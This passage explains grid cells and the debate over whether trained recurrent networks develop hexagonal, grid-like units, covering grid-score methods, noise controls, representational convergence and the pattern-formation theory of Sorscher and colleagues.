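# Grid cells in trained neural networks and the evidence that networks converge on the same representations

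## What are grid cells, and what would it mean for networks to converge on them?

A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal stands at any point of a regular lattice across the ground. Neighbouring points form equilateral triangles, and the six nearest neighbours of each point form a hexagon, so researchers call the same lattice either triangular or hexagonal. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region of the mammalian brain one synapse away from the hippocampus. A Norwegian group led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser discovered them in rats in 2005. Other groups have since reported them in bats, monkeys and humans, according to *Correlations and Functional Connections in a Population of Grid Cells*.

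Artificial neural networks sometimes develop units that resemble grid cells. When researchers trained networks to track a position in a simulated room, some of the internal units became active at the points of a lattice. Some researchers took this as evidence that different systems facing the same problem arrive at the same internal code. Later experiments with thousands of networks showed that the lattice depends heavily on the experimenter's choices. The dispute matters beyond neuroscience because some researchers now make a similar claim about large vision and language models, that they come to represent the world in the same way.

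### Place cells, grid cells and modules

Place cells in the hippocampus, which O'Keefe and Dostrovsky described in 1971, each fire at one or a few places in an environment, so an observer can work out where the animal is from which cells are active. Stensola and Moser (2016), in *Grid Cells and Spatial Maps in Entorhinal Cortex and Hippocampus*, recount how a search for the source of this signal led to grid cells. Place cells in one part of the hippocampus kept their tuning after experimenters destroyed the input from a neighbouring part, so the signal probably came from elsewhere, and the entorhinal cortex was the obvious candidate.

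Three properties describe a grid cell's lattice. Spacing is the shortest distance between two firing fields, orientation is the angle of the lattice relative to the room, and phase is where the lattice sits, that is, how far it has slid from some reference point. A common idealisation, which *Hexagons all the way down* uses, adds up three plane waves:

g(x) = cos(k₁·(x − φ)) + cos(k₂·(x − φ)) + cos(k₃·(x − φ))

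Here x is the animal's position and φ is the phase. The vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ have equal length and point in directions 60 degrees apart. At x = φ, all three waves peak together and their sum is 3. Away from that point they partly cancel, until they peak together again one lattice spacing away. Longer k vectors give a tighter lattice, and changing φ only shifts the pattern.

*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews theories about why the brain uses the grid cell code and lists four facts that a model should reproduce.

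1. Single cells fire in a hexagonal lattice.
2. Grid cells come in modules. All the cells of a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in phase, and between them their phases cover the whole repeating unit of the lattice evenly.
3. One animal has several modules, with different spacings.
4. Alongside the pure grid cells there are conjunctive cells, which fire at lattice points only when the animal is also heading in a particular direction.

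The second and third facts took longer to establish than the first because early recordings included too few cells to distinguish a smooth range of spacings from a series of jumps. In 2012, *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* used recordings of up to 186 grid cells in a single rat to show that the cells fall into a small number of distinct clusters. Stensola and Moser put the number of modules per animal in the upper single digits. The ratio between successive modules' spacings varies considerably within an animal, but its mean across animals is 1.42, close to the square root of 2. For one rat, *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* gives spacings of about 61 cm and 85 cm for two modules, a ratio of 1.39. The modules are also partly independent. When experimenters moved a wall of the enclosure, all the cells in a module stretched or squeezed their lattices together,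 but different modules in the same animal did so by different amounts.

### Path integration, and why shifted copies help

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Suppose a mouse leaves its nest, runs 30 cm east and then 40 cm north. The nest is now 30 cm west and 40 cm south, a straight run of 50 cm, and the mouse can head towards it without seeing anything. But errors also add up. If the mouse underestimates every movement on the way out by 5 per cent, it stops 2.5 cm short of the nest, and on a trip ten times as long it stops 25 cm short. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, saw such a pattern in 17 mice that had to find a lever in the dark and then run home. The mice made larger errors in homing direction after longer searches.

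A brain or a network that does this needs an internal code for position, g(x), and a way to turn g(x) into g(x + Δx) after a step Δx. Dorrell and Whittington compare three codes. Place cells are easy to update, since the active cell and the step together determine which cell fires next, but every position needs its own cell. Cells that each fire at several unrelated places can encode far more positions, because each position has its own combination of active cells. But they are harder to update, because one active cell no longer determines which cell should fire next, and the system has to learn a separate transition for each combination.

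Modules of shifted copies avoid most of this trouble, as a simple one-dimensional example shows. A 200 cm track is divided into 20 positions 10 cm apart. Module A has four cells and repeats every 40 cm, and module B has five cells and repeats every 50 cm. The cells in each module are numbered from zero. An animal starts at 20 cm and makes three moves.

| Move | Position | Place cell | Cell in module A | Cell in module B |
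|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 20 cm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| +50 cm | 70 cm | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| +30 cm | 100 cm | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| −60 cm | 40 cm | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A move of 30 cm advances each module by three cells, wrapping around to cell 0 after the last one, wherever the animal is on the track. One module is not enough to locate the animal, since cell 2 of module A is active at both 20 cm and 100 cm, but the combination of active cells in the two modules repeats only every 200 cm, the least common multiple of 40 and 50. Nine cells can therefore distinguish 20 positions, which would otherwise take 20 place cells. With square lattices in two dimensions, the same scheme needs 16 + 25 = 41 cells for 400 positions. Real modules have hexagonal lattices and spacings that are not in whole-number ratios, but the same principle applies.

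The brain may carry out the update using the conjunctive cells of the fourth fact. In the leading account, the continuous attractor network, connections among the cells of a module hold the activity in a single bump. Each pure grid cell excites conjunctive cells that have the same lattice and a preferred heading, and these excite pure grid cells whose lattices are shifted slightly further along that heading. When the animal moves east, the conjunctive cells that prefer east are the most active and push the bump east. Dorrell and Whittington cite measured connections between the two cell types that match this shifted wiring, and experiments in which damage to the grid system impaired path integration.

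### How researchers train a network on the task

The units of a recurrent neural network pass activity to one another at every time step, so the network's state depends on its past, which gives it the memory that path integration requires. *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) was one of the first reports of grid-like units. It used a network of 100 hidden units that received the simulated animal's speed and direction at each step. Each hidden unit kept nine tenths of its previous activation and added one tenth of its new input, which was a weighted sum of the other units' activities and the speed and direction signals, plus a constant and some noise. A nonlinear function then turned the activation into the activity that other units received. Two output units computed weighted sums of the hidden activities, and the network was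 trained to make these sums match the animal's x and y coordinates.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. If the animal is at (80, 90) and the network outputs (77, 94), the squared errors are 9 and 16 and their mean is 12.5. Cueva and Wei averaged this error over 500 time steps and many simulated walks, and added penalties for large weights and high activity. Apart from the penalties, the loss depends only on the outputs, so the hidden units can take on any pattern of activity from which the output weights can recover the position.

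Several technical choices matter a great deal, including the nonlinearity and the seed. The tanh function, the nonlinearity Cueva and Wei used, maps any activation to a value between −1 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so a ReLU unit, like a real neuron, cannot fire at a negative rate. The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Runs that differ only in seed show how much a result depends on chance.

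Of the design choices, researchers have argued longest about the target code, the form in which the network has to output position. The simplest target is plain coordinates. Many researchers instead train the network to reproduce the activity of a population of simulated place cells, each with its own centre in the room. If a simulated place cell has a Gaussian profile 12 cm wide, its target activity is 1 at its centre, 0.61 at a distance of 12 cm, 0.14 at 24 cm and 0.01 at 36 cm. A difference-of-Gaussians (DoG) target subtracts a wider Gaussian from a narrow one, which gives the simulated cell an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround. A difference-of-softmaxes (DoS) target does nearly the same, but first normalises the centre and the surround across all the simulated place cells. All of these targets specify the same position, but because the outputs are only weighted sums of hidden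 activity, each target requires the hidden units to supply different spatial patterns.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete describe the set-up that most of the field uses in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). The simulated room measures 2.2 m by 2.2 m. The network receives a starting position and then only velocities. They count the task as solved if an observer can decode the network's position to within 10 cm. After training, experimenters run the network along paths that cover the whole room and record each hidden unit's average activity at each position. The result is the unit's rate map, the counterpart of a map of a neuron's firing in a real enclosure. A unit is grid-like if its rate map resembles a grid cell's.

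### Three levels of agreement

A convergence claim holds that separately trained systems arrive at the same internal representation. Such a claim can refer to quite different things.

Two systems agree at the level of unit tuning if their units can be paired one-to-one so that both units in each pair respond to the same inputs in the same way. "This network has grid cells" is a claim about unit tuning, since it concerns the rate maps of individual units.

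Population activity can be described without regard to which unit is which. The activity of n units at one moment is a point in an n-dimensional space, and as the animal moves, the points trace out a shape. Geometry describes the distances within that shape, while topology is coarser and describes its connected pieces and holes. A grid module should produce a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because its activity repeats after one spacing along either of two axes of the lattice. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for a torus in recordings of six modules from three rats. As the rats foraged in an open enclosure, all six modules showed the single connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity expected of a torus.

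The third level is mechanism, meaning how a system updates the representation and what the representation is for. One network might use conjunctive cells to move a bump of activity. Another might keep its running total of position in other units and compute the lattice from them as a by-product. Even if the two lattices were identical, damaging the lattice units would ruin path integration in the first network but not in the second.

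Two networks can have the same geometry even if their units have different tuning. For example, network A has two hidden units, one active in proportion to the distance east of the nest and the other in proportion to the distance north. At (30, 40) its activities are 30 and 40. Network B has the same code rotated by 45 degrees, so its first unit computes (east + north)/√2 and its second computes (north − east)/√2. At the same place its activities are 49.5 and 7.1. No unit in B has the same tuning as any unit in A, but the distance between the activities at the nest and at (30, 40) is 50 in both networks, and every other distance matches too. If B's output weights undo the rotation, the two networks give identical answers. Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that a population's tuning curves determine its geometry, but many different sets of tuning curves produce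 the same geometry. Most popular similarity scores ignore rotations and would rate A and B as identical.

The geometry of hidden activity can also vary without changing a network's behaviour. If we double the activity of A's first unit and halve the output weight that reads it, the network's answers stay the same, but (30, 0) becomes twice as far from the nest in hidden activity as (0, 30). Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed this in general for networks with two layers and no nonlinearity. With input weights W₁ and output weights W₂, the weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ compute the same function for any invertible matrix Q, since Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. They illustrated this with a solution in which the hidden activities for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, with no effect on the task. A network that has to tolerate noise in its own weights has less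 freedom, and the similarities among its hidden activities must reflect the task. Simulations of nonlinear networks supported this. Convergence therefore needs an explanation beyond a shared task, and robustness to weight noise could be one.

Even within a single brain, one level can change while another persists. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, grid cells showed clear lattices while the mice foraged at random and lost them during the homing task. Rate maps from two foraging sessions had a median correlation of 0.81, against 0.01 between foraging and homing in the dark. An experimenter with only the homing rate maps would have concluded that the mice had no grid cells. But the relations among the cells persisted. Across 1,863 pairs, how strongly two cells fired together in one condition correlated at 0.89 with how strongly they did so in the other. Peng and colleagues trace the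 loss of the lattice to a change of reference point, since the pattern re-anchored to the lever in the middle of a trial, and to a gradual drift in the direction the cells encoded.

Shared tuning is a much more demanding kind of representational match than the other, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it should surprise us when it appears. Any system that finds ripe apples in photographs will presumably form some representation of round red objects, but there are countless ways to spread that representation over a large number of units. However, a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately makes some rotations of a code workable and others not, so individual units in different networks may still end up with similar tuning. In the toy example, the second unit of network B has an activity of −7.1 at (40, 30), which a ReLU would set to zero, losing the information. Khosla and Williams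 did find single-unit tuning preserved above chance in deep layers of artificial and biological networks.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes internally by studying its units, its weights and the directions in its activity space (a direction is a fixed weighted combination of units). The work is slow, and much of its value depends on whether a finding about one model holds for others, a property called universality. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) asks whether a canonical set of features for a given kind of data emerges consistently across neural systems. It adds that if directions are the meaningful parts of a network, they should match across systems better than single neurons do.

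Some evidence supports convergence. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that when networks with the same architecture were trained independently on the same data, rotations and reflections were enough to align their representations layer by layer. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites work that extends this similarity to different architectures and training objectives, and even to vision and language models. It adds that if a network's internal structure mostly reflects its data, studying networks may amount to studying the data. It also warns that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures it.

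Which findings carry over from one network to another depends on the level at which the two agree. Suppose a researcher has learned to read an animal's eastward position from the first unit of network A. Reading network B the same way when the animal is at (30, 40) gives 49.5 instead of 30. If the two networks' representations have the same geometry, the method can still work, but only after the researcher has recorded both networks at the same positions and fitted the rotation between them. Even then, an intervention may not transfer. Changing the activity along the right direction alters B's behaviour only if B uses that direction to compute its output, and comparing activities alone cannot establish that.

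## How were hexagonal units found in trained networks, and how are they told from noise?

Two papers in 2018 reported grid-like units in networks that had learned to path-integrate. In earlier path-integrating models of grid cells, modellers had chosen the connections by hand to produce a lattice, whereas these networks learned their connections through training. The two papers used different networks and target codes. One group identified grid-like units by looking at the rate maps, while the other computed a numerical score. Much of the later dispute concerns that score, including the values it gives for maps that contain no lattice.

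### Lattices that followed the shape of the room

Cueva and Wei trained a 100-unit tanh network to output plain coordinates in square, triangular and hexagonal rooms. "Surprisingly, we find that grid-like spatial response patterns emerge in trained networks," they wrote. They sorted the units by inspecting their rate maps. Some units had several round firing fields on a regular lattice. Border units were active along a wall, and band-like units were active in parallel stripes, usually aligned with a wall. Most of the rest had stable maps with no regular pattern.

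The units' lattices were mostly rectangular in the square room and came closer to triangular only in the triangular and hexagonal rooms. They also repeated only a few times across the room and did not come in a range of spacings. Grid cells are defined by a triangular lattice, also called hexagonal, and real ones usually keep it even in a square enclosure. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have presumably lived in rooms of other shapes, and suggested testing rats raised in a single square room.

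Cueva and Wei found lattices only when they included the penalty on high activity, added noise to the units, and set the speed input to zero for much of the time (90 per cent, for example), so that the network had to remember its position despite the noise. Border units appeared early in training and lattices later. This roughly matches the order in young rats, where border cells are present at about two weeks and grid cells mature at about four.

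Encounters with walls also reduced the network's error, which grew while the simulated animal crossed open ground. With these corrections, the error stayed stable on runs at least 10,000 times longer than those used in training.

### Place-cell targets and a separate layer

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues made the stronger claim that hexagonal patterns emerge in a square room. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose units have learned gates that control what they store and discard. It had 128 units and received the simulated animal's speed and turning rate.

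The grid-like units appeared in a separate layer of 512 linear units, which received the LSTM's activity. This layer drove the outputs, which had to match 256 simulated place cells and 12 head-direction cells, each tuned to one facing direction. The place cells were narrow Gaussians with a width parameter of 1 cm. During training, Banino and colleagues applied dropout, which silenced a random half of the 512 units at each time step. The units in this layer had no connections to one another and sent nothing back to the LSTM, so only the LSTM could carry the position estimate from one time step to the next.

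After a 15-second walk, the trained network's position error averaged 16 cm, against 91 cm for an untrained one. The paper reports that units in the linear layer developed "stable spatial activity profiles similar to those of neurons within the entorhinal network". By the group's criterion, 129 of the 512 units (25.2 per cent) resembled grid cells, while 10.2 per cent resembled head-direction cells and 8.7 per cent border cells. The spacings of the grid-like units ranged from 28 to 115 cm and fell into three clusters, centred on 47, 70 and 106 cm. The ratio of spacings between neighbouring clusters was about 1.5, close to the mean of 1.42 in rats.

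Banino and colleagues then trained the network again from 100 different seeds. Grid-like units appeared every time, making up an average of 23 per cent of units, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Without dropout, none appeared. The count was stable across seeds, but every run used the same criterion for grid-like units, so repeating the training could not show that the counted units were hexagonal.

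The paper's larger claim was that these units help an agent navigate. The group built the network into an agent that learned to find goals in virtual mazes. The agent's controller received the linear layer's current activity and its activity at the last visit to the goal. In one multi-room maze, the agent scored 346.5 on average, against 261 for an expert human player. In a simpler arena, silencing the quarter of units with the highest grid scores in the stored goal code cut the agent's score to 126.1, compared with 152.5 for silencing a random quarter. The high-scoring units therefore contributed more than the others. But the comparison only ranks units by grid score, so it can't show whether the highest-scoring units fired in hexagonal lattices.

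Public accounts stressed the resemblance. DeepMind (2018) called its grid units "strikingly similar" to biological grid cells and wrote of "compelling support" for the theory that grid cells give animals a Euclidean framework for navigation. Nautilus' *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells* reported that the similarity extended to the approximately hexagonal arrangement.

### From a rate map to a grid score

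Banino and colleagues used the grid score, also called gridness, to arrive at the count of 129. Neuroscientists had devised this score for recorded cells.

1. They computed the unit's rate map on a grid of 32 by 32 bins, each about 7 cm wide.
2. They slid a copy of the rate map over the original and, for every possible shift, computed the correlation between the overlapping parts. The result is the autocorrelogram, a map whose axes are the size and direction of the shift. Its centre is always a peak, because an unshifted copy matches perfectly. A hexagonal lattice gives six more peaks around the centre, one for each shift that carries a firing field onto one of its neighbours.
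3. They cut out a ring around the centre, leaving out the central peak.
4. They rotated the ring by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and each time correlated it with the unrotated ring.
5. They took the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees and subtracted the highest of those at 30, 90 and 150 degrees.
6. They repeated steps 3 to 5 with larger rings, widening the outer radius from 8 bins to 20 in steps of two, and kept the highest result.

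Writing c for the correlation after a given rotation, the score for one ring is

score = min(c₆₀, c₁₂₀) − max(c₃₀, c₉₀, c₁₅₀)

Six evenly spaced peaks line up with one another after a rotation of 60 or 120 degrees and fall in the gaps after a rotation of 30, 90 or 150 degrees. In the ideal case, the correlations are 1 at 60 and 120 degrees and −1 at the other three angles, which gives a score of 2.

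Real rings contain a mixture of waves with different numbers of peaks. Suppose that 70 per cent of the variance around a narrow ring comes from a wave with six peaks and 30 per cent from a wave with two, as might happen if the lattice is stretched along one direction. When a wave with k peaks is rotated by an angle α, its correlation with the original is cos(kα). Each wave contributes to the ring's overall correlation in proportion to its variance.

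| Rotation | Six-peak part | Two-peak part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | −0.70 | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| 60° | +0.70 | −0.15 | +0.55 |
| 90° | −0.70 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| 120° | +0.70 | −0.15 | +0.55 |
| 150° | −0.70 | +0.15 | −0.55 |

The score is 0.55 − (−0.55) = 1.10. If we averaged the correlations in each group instead of taking the extremes, the same ring would score 0.55 − (−0.70) = 1.25, so scores from different variants of the formula are not directly comparable. A square lattice gives a ring with four peaks, for which c₆₀ and c₁₂₀ are −0.5 and c₉₀ is 1, so its score is −1.5. The square lattices that Cueva and Wei found would therefore fail this test even if they were perfectly regular.

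### High scores without a lattice

The score measures the symmetry of the autocorrelogram, which is more symmetric than the map it comes from. Shifting a copy of the map 20 cm east gives the same overlap as shifting it 20 cm west, so every autocorrelogram looks the same after a half-turn. A pattern with threefold symmetry therefore produces an autocorrelogram with sixfold symmetry at step 2.

A unit with a single firing field, and so no lattice, can score 1.86 if the field is an equilateral triangle. When a copy of the field is shifted by half a side length along one of the triangle's sides, it overlaps 25 per cent of the original. When it is shifted the same distance at right angles to a side, it overlaps only 18 per cent. The overlap rises and falls six times as the direction of the shift goes round the circle. On a narrow ring at that distance, the correlations are therefore exactly 1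 for rotations of 60 and 120 degrees and about −0.86 for rotations of 30, 90 and 150 degrees. A wider ring would lower the score, because the overlap also shrinks with distance in every direction. Rotation doesn't change that pattern, so it raises the correlations at 30, 90 and 150 degrees while those at 60 and 120 stay at 1. But step 6 keeps the most favourable ring. Three separate fields at the corners of an equilateral triangle have the same effect, since the shifts that carry one field onto another point in six directions 60 degrees apart.

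The number of units counted as grid-like also depends on the threshold, which Banino and colleagues set at 0.37. In the mixture of two-peak and six-peak waves above, the score equals three times the six-peak wave's share of the variance, minus 1. A ring therefore passes 0.37 once the six-peak wave accounts for 46 per cent of its variance. A threshold of 1 would require 67 per cent.

The 0.37 threshold came from a null distribution, the set of scores expected when hexagonal structure is absent. The group divided each unit's rate map into its firing fields, moved the fields to random places and recomputed the score, 100 times per unit. For each unit they found the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled maps exceeded, then averaged these scores across units. As a check, they also scored units from 500 untrained networks, which gave a lower threshold. With a 5 per cent cut-off, about 26 of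 512 units should pass by chance, far fewer than the 129 that did. This comparison is valid only if the shuffled maps resemble those of units without a lattice.

### The comparison with filtered noise

The first doubts came from attempts to reproduce the maps. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues at Stanford retrained the LSTM design with its narrow place-cell targets. They obtained "amorphous" patterns, with fields spaced at roughly regular distances but in no consistent arrangement, and only an occasional pattern looked hexagonal. Their theory of why some targets give square lattices and others hexagonal ones implied that such hexagons would arise by accident.

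In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, the same group (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) found that the published maps of Banino and colleagues' units scored no higher than maps of low-pass-filtered noise. Even the 25 highest-scoring units lacked the regular hexagonal firing of recorded grid cells.

Low-pass filtering removes fine detail and leaves only gradual variation. To make a noise map, Sorscher and colleagues drew a random strength for every wave with a spatial frequency between 0 and 0.0625 cycles per pixel and added the waves together. They then cut out a piece of 40 by 40 pixels. The shortest wave is 16 pixels long, so it repeats only two and a half times across the piece. The resulting map is smooth, with a few bumps in random places, and does not depend on navigation or training. Scoring many such maps by the same procedure gives the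 null distribution.

If a quarter of the noise maps scored above 0.37, then a quarter of a network's units scoring above 0.37 would not be evidence of a lattice, even if retraining the network repeatedly gave the same result.

The two null distributions probably disagree because only one preserves the even spacing of bumps found in smooth maps. Neighbouring bumps in a smooth map cannot lie much closer together than its shortest wavelength allows, so they end up fairly evenly spaced without forming a lattice. Moving fields to random places removes this even spacing as well as any hexagonal order, so a unit can score higher than the shuffled maps merely because it is smooth. With only a few bumps per map, some near-triangular arrangements will also occur by chance. Filtered noise keeps the smoothness and is therefore the fairer comparison, but its cut-off frequency must be chosen to suit the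 units under test, because it sets how many bumps fit in a map.

The noise result is a negative finding only about the hexagons of one set of units. The network still tracked position accurately, and its units had stable spatial maps. The grid score can also be informative in other networks. When Sorscher and colleagues trained a simpler recurrent network on a DoS target and replaced tanh with ReLU, the scores rose clearly and many units developed regular hexagonal maps.

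Researchers still rely on high-scoring examples. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM to predict an agent's movements and reported grid-cell-like codes in it. They showed maps of individual units with their grid scores, and showed that the top units' scores rose during training. The best of several hundred noise maps will also have a high score, so a fair test compares a selected unit with the best of as many noise maps as there were units to choose from.

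### Beyond the walls of the training room

Sorscher and colleagues also removed a wall of the simulated room and let the animal walk out. The hidden units in Banino and colleagues' network usually froze at the activity they had reached at the boundary, whereas the firing of biological grid cells still carries information about location after an experimenter removes a wall.

This failure is evidence of how the network tracks position. A code made of shifted copies has the same update rule everywhere, so it should work just as well a metre outside the room. A network whose activity stops changing at the edge has learned a rule that holds only for the places it visited in training. Both rules can give low error inside the training room, so error measured there doesn't show which one a network has learned. Sorscher and colleagues found that, in the simpler network, a small penalty on large recurrent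 weights was enough to make path integration continue well beyond the walls.

Banino and colleagues had reported success in a larger space. After training in mazes 2.7 m long, their agent scored 366.5 in a maze 4.25 m long without retraining, while an agent using simulated place cells scored 175.7. But their agent also had a vision module, which supplied estimates of its position about 5 per cent of the time and so let it correct accumulated errors. The test with the missing wall provided only movement signals, so it isolated path integration.

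### Matched simulations in recordings from animals

Recordings from real neurons need the same kind of control. Carpenter, Blackstad and colleagues examined whether place cells in rats are tuned to egocentric bearing, the direction of a point relative to the way the animal is facing. Using established methods, they confirmed the tuning in the recorded cells but also found it frequently in simulated data, which revealed a high rate of false positives.

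Kerscher (2026), in *Grid-cell firing fields lack local sixfold symmetry*, used a more elaborate control to test whether each firing field of a grid cell is round or has six slight lobes that reflect the lattice's sixfold symmetry. The data came from one module that Gardner and colleagues had recorded in one rat for about 140 minutes. For each cell, Kerscher chose the field nearest the centre of the enclosure, corrected for overall stretching of the lattice, and measured how firing varied with direction around the field's centre. The measurement covered distances from 0.1 to 0.4 of the lattice spacing, because beyond about half the spacing the six neighbouring fields would themselves produce a sixfold pattern. The statistic was the share of the directional variation in firing that repeats six times per turn.

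Even a perfectly round field would give a share above zero, because a rat crosses the field unevenly and a neuron fires a limited number of spikes, so some sixfold variation appears by chance. To measure how much, Kerscher simulated each cell 100 times with round fields, using that cell's own lattice spacing, field width and distortion, the rat's actual coverage of the enclosure, and nearly the same number of spikes. A second set of 100 simulations per cell added only a weak sixfold modulation to each field. Kerscher analyzed all the simulated data in the same way as the recordings, and 137 cells had enough usable simulations of both kinds.

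The recorded fields did not differ reliably from the round simulations (p = 0.28). The sixfold share was higher than the round simulations predicted in 58 of the 137 cells and lower in 79. It was higher than the simulations with built-in lobes predicted in only 28 cells and lower in 109, a difference far beyond chance.

Without the second set of simulations, a failure to find lobes might only mean that the method could not detect them. When Kerscher halved the strength of the built-in modulation, the recorded fields were still distinguishable from the simulated ones, but at a quarter of the original strength they were not, so very weak lobes remain possible. The result also comes from only one module in one animal.

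For units in trained networks, the filtered-noise maps of Sorscher and colleagues correspond to Kerscher's round fields. Simulated lattices with increasing irregularity would correspond to the lobed fields, and would show how distorted a lattice can become before its grid score falls into the range of noise.

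## Why do hexagons appear when they do?

Two years before the 2018 papers, hexagonal maps had appeared in a simulated network that did no path integration at all. Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, connected 625 simulated place cells to a single output unit. The unit had no memory and received no information about movement. Its activity was a weighted sum of the place cells' activities as a simulated animal wandered around a square arena. The weights changed according to Oja's rule:

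ΔJᵢ = ε(ψrᵢ − ψ²Jᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the activity of place cell i, Jᵢ is its weight, ψ is the output and ε is a small learning rate. The first term strengthens a weight when the place cell and the output are active together, and the second keeps the weights from growing without limit. The weights converge to the first principal component of the inputs, which is the weighted combination that varies the most.

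With unrestricted weights, the output unit developed a square pattern. Connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are mostly excitatory, so Dordek and colleagues set any weight that became negative to zero. The pattern became hexagonal. Over about 1,500 runs, the mean grid score, using the variant that averages the correlations, was 1.07 with this restriction and 0.30 without it. The map ended up hexagonal even when the weights started in a square or striped pattern.

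The inputs also had to average to zero. Plain Gaussian place cells produced no hexagons, even with nonnegative weights. Hexagons appeared when each place cell had an inhibitory surround that cancelled its centre, or when the unit received changes in the place cells' activity instead of the activity itself.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same dependence in networks that do path-integrate. They compared a one-layer network like Dordek's, a simple recurrent network, and the LSTM design of Banino and colleagues. The last two received only velocities and had to output place-cell activity. All three responded the same way to changes in the place cells and the constraint.

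| Place-cell profile | Constraint | Maps in all three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Broad Gaussian | none | square lattices |
| Centre and surround | none | irregular, roughly evenly spaced fields |
| Centre and surround | nonnegative | hexagonal lattices |

The theory that Sorscher and colleagues published in 2019 and extended in 2023 explains all three rows.

### The position-encoding problem

As part of its task, each of these networks has to find hidden activity from which a single layer of weights can reconstruct the place cells. The theory covers only this part, not how a network computes its hidden activity.

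Divide the arena into small bins. The rate map of one hidden unit is then a list of numbers g, one for each bin. The targets form a matrix P with a row for each bin and a column for each place cell. The unit drives each place cell through one weight, and for any given g there is a best set of weights. After substituting those weights, Sorscher and colleagues arrive at this objective:

minimise ‖P − ggᵀP‖² + s(g), subject to gᵀg = 1

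The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over all bins and place cells. The second, s(g), penalizes negative activity. The condition gᵀg = 1 fixes the unit's total squared activity, so only the shape of the map matters.

Multiplying out the first term gives

‖P − ggᵀP‖² = ‖P‖² − gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ

Since ‖P‖² does not depend on g, minimising the error means maximising gᵀΣg, where Σ is the correlation matrix of the targets. Its entry for two positions is large and positive if the same place cells are active at both, and negative if the cells active at one are suppressed at the other.

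Without s(g), this is a standard linear algebra problem, and the solution is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a map that Σ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If ‖P‖² is 100 and the largest eigenvalue is 40, the best single unit removes 40 per cent of the squared error. This eigenvector is also the first principal component of the place cells' activity, which is why Dordek's network produced the same maps.

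### Why the eigenvectors are waves

If identical place cells cover the arena evenly, the similarity between the target codes at two positions depends only on the displacement between those positions. Applying Σ to a map replaces the value at each position with a weighted sum of the values at all positions, where the weights depend only on displacement.

In one dimension, take the map cos(kx) and consider the two positions at a distance d on either side of x. Both have the same weight, and their values add up to

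cos(k(x + d)) + cos(k(x − d)) = 2cos(kd) · cos(kx)

The result is the original wave times a number that does not depend on x. The other pairs of positions also give multiples of the same wave, so cos(kx) is an eigenvector. The same argument in two dimensions gives plane waves, which rise and fall along one direction and stay constant at right angles to it. In a real arena, the walls break the symmetry near the edges, so the eigenvectors are only approximately plane waves.

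A wave's eigenvalue is its power in the place-cell profile, which is the squared magnitude of the profile's Fourier transform at the wave's frequency. Frequencies are in radians per metre, so a wave of frequency k repeats every 2π/k metres.

The name "pattern formation" comes from what happens during learning. If we improve g in small steps, it changes as

dg/dt = Σg − λg

where λ holds the total activity in check. Activity at one position increases activity wherever the target code is similar and decreases it wherever the code is opposite. Each wave in the initial random map grows exponentially, at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so small differences compound. If two waves start out equal and grow at rates of 1.0 and 0.9, the first is about 150 times as strong after 50 units of time. Similar equations describe how spots and stripes form in chemical mixtures.

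Sorscher and colleagues also showed that a rectified version of this equation has almost the same form as a continuous attractor network, with the connections between neurons replacing Σ. But the attractor network's pattern forms across a sheet of neurons while the animal is at one position, whereas the theory describes a pattern that forms across positions during training. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that the theory does not explain how a trained network learns to hold its pattern steady and shift it as the animal moves.

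### A ring of equally good frequencies

The power of a plain Gaussian profile is highest at zero frequency and falls as frequency rises. If a DoG profile's centre and surround have equal total strength, its power peaks at an intermediate frequency, as in a bandpass filter. A very slow wave hardly changes across the profile, so the contributions of the centre and surround cancel. A very fast wave rises and falls several times within the centre, so it averages out there.

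Because the profile is circular, a wave's power doesn't depend on its direction. If we plot each wave as a point in the wave's direction, at a distance from the origin equal to its frequency, the waves with the highest power form a ring. All mixtures of waves on the ring reconstruct the targets equally well, whether they produce stripes, squares, hexagons or an irregular pattern.

The finite arena explains the square lattices. Joining its opposite edges, the usual simplification, allows only waves that fit a whole number of times in each direction. Their frequencies form a square grid of points in the plot. With broad Gaussian targets, the strongest waves apart from the constant are the slowest ones that fit, and these run parallel to the walls. Adding one along each wall gives a square lattice whose size depends on the arena. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result needs special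 assumptions, including a small arena and hidden units forced to differ from one another. Without such assumptions, the constant map, which has no pattern, should dominate.

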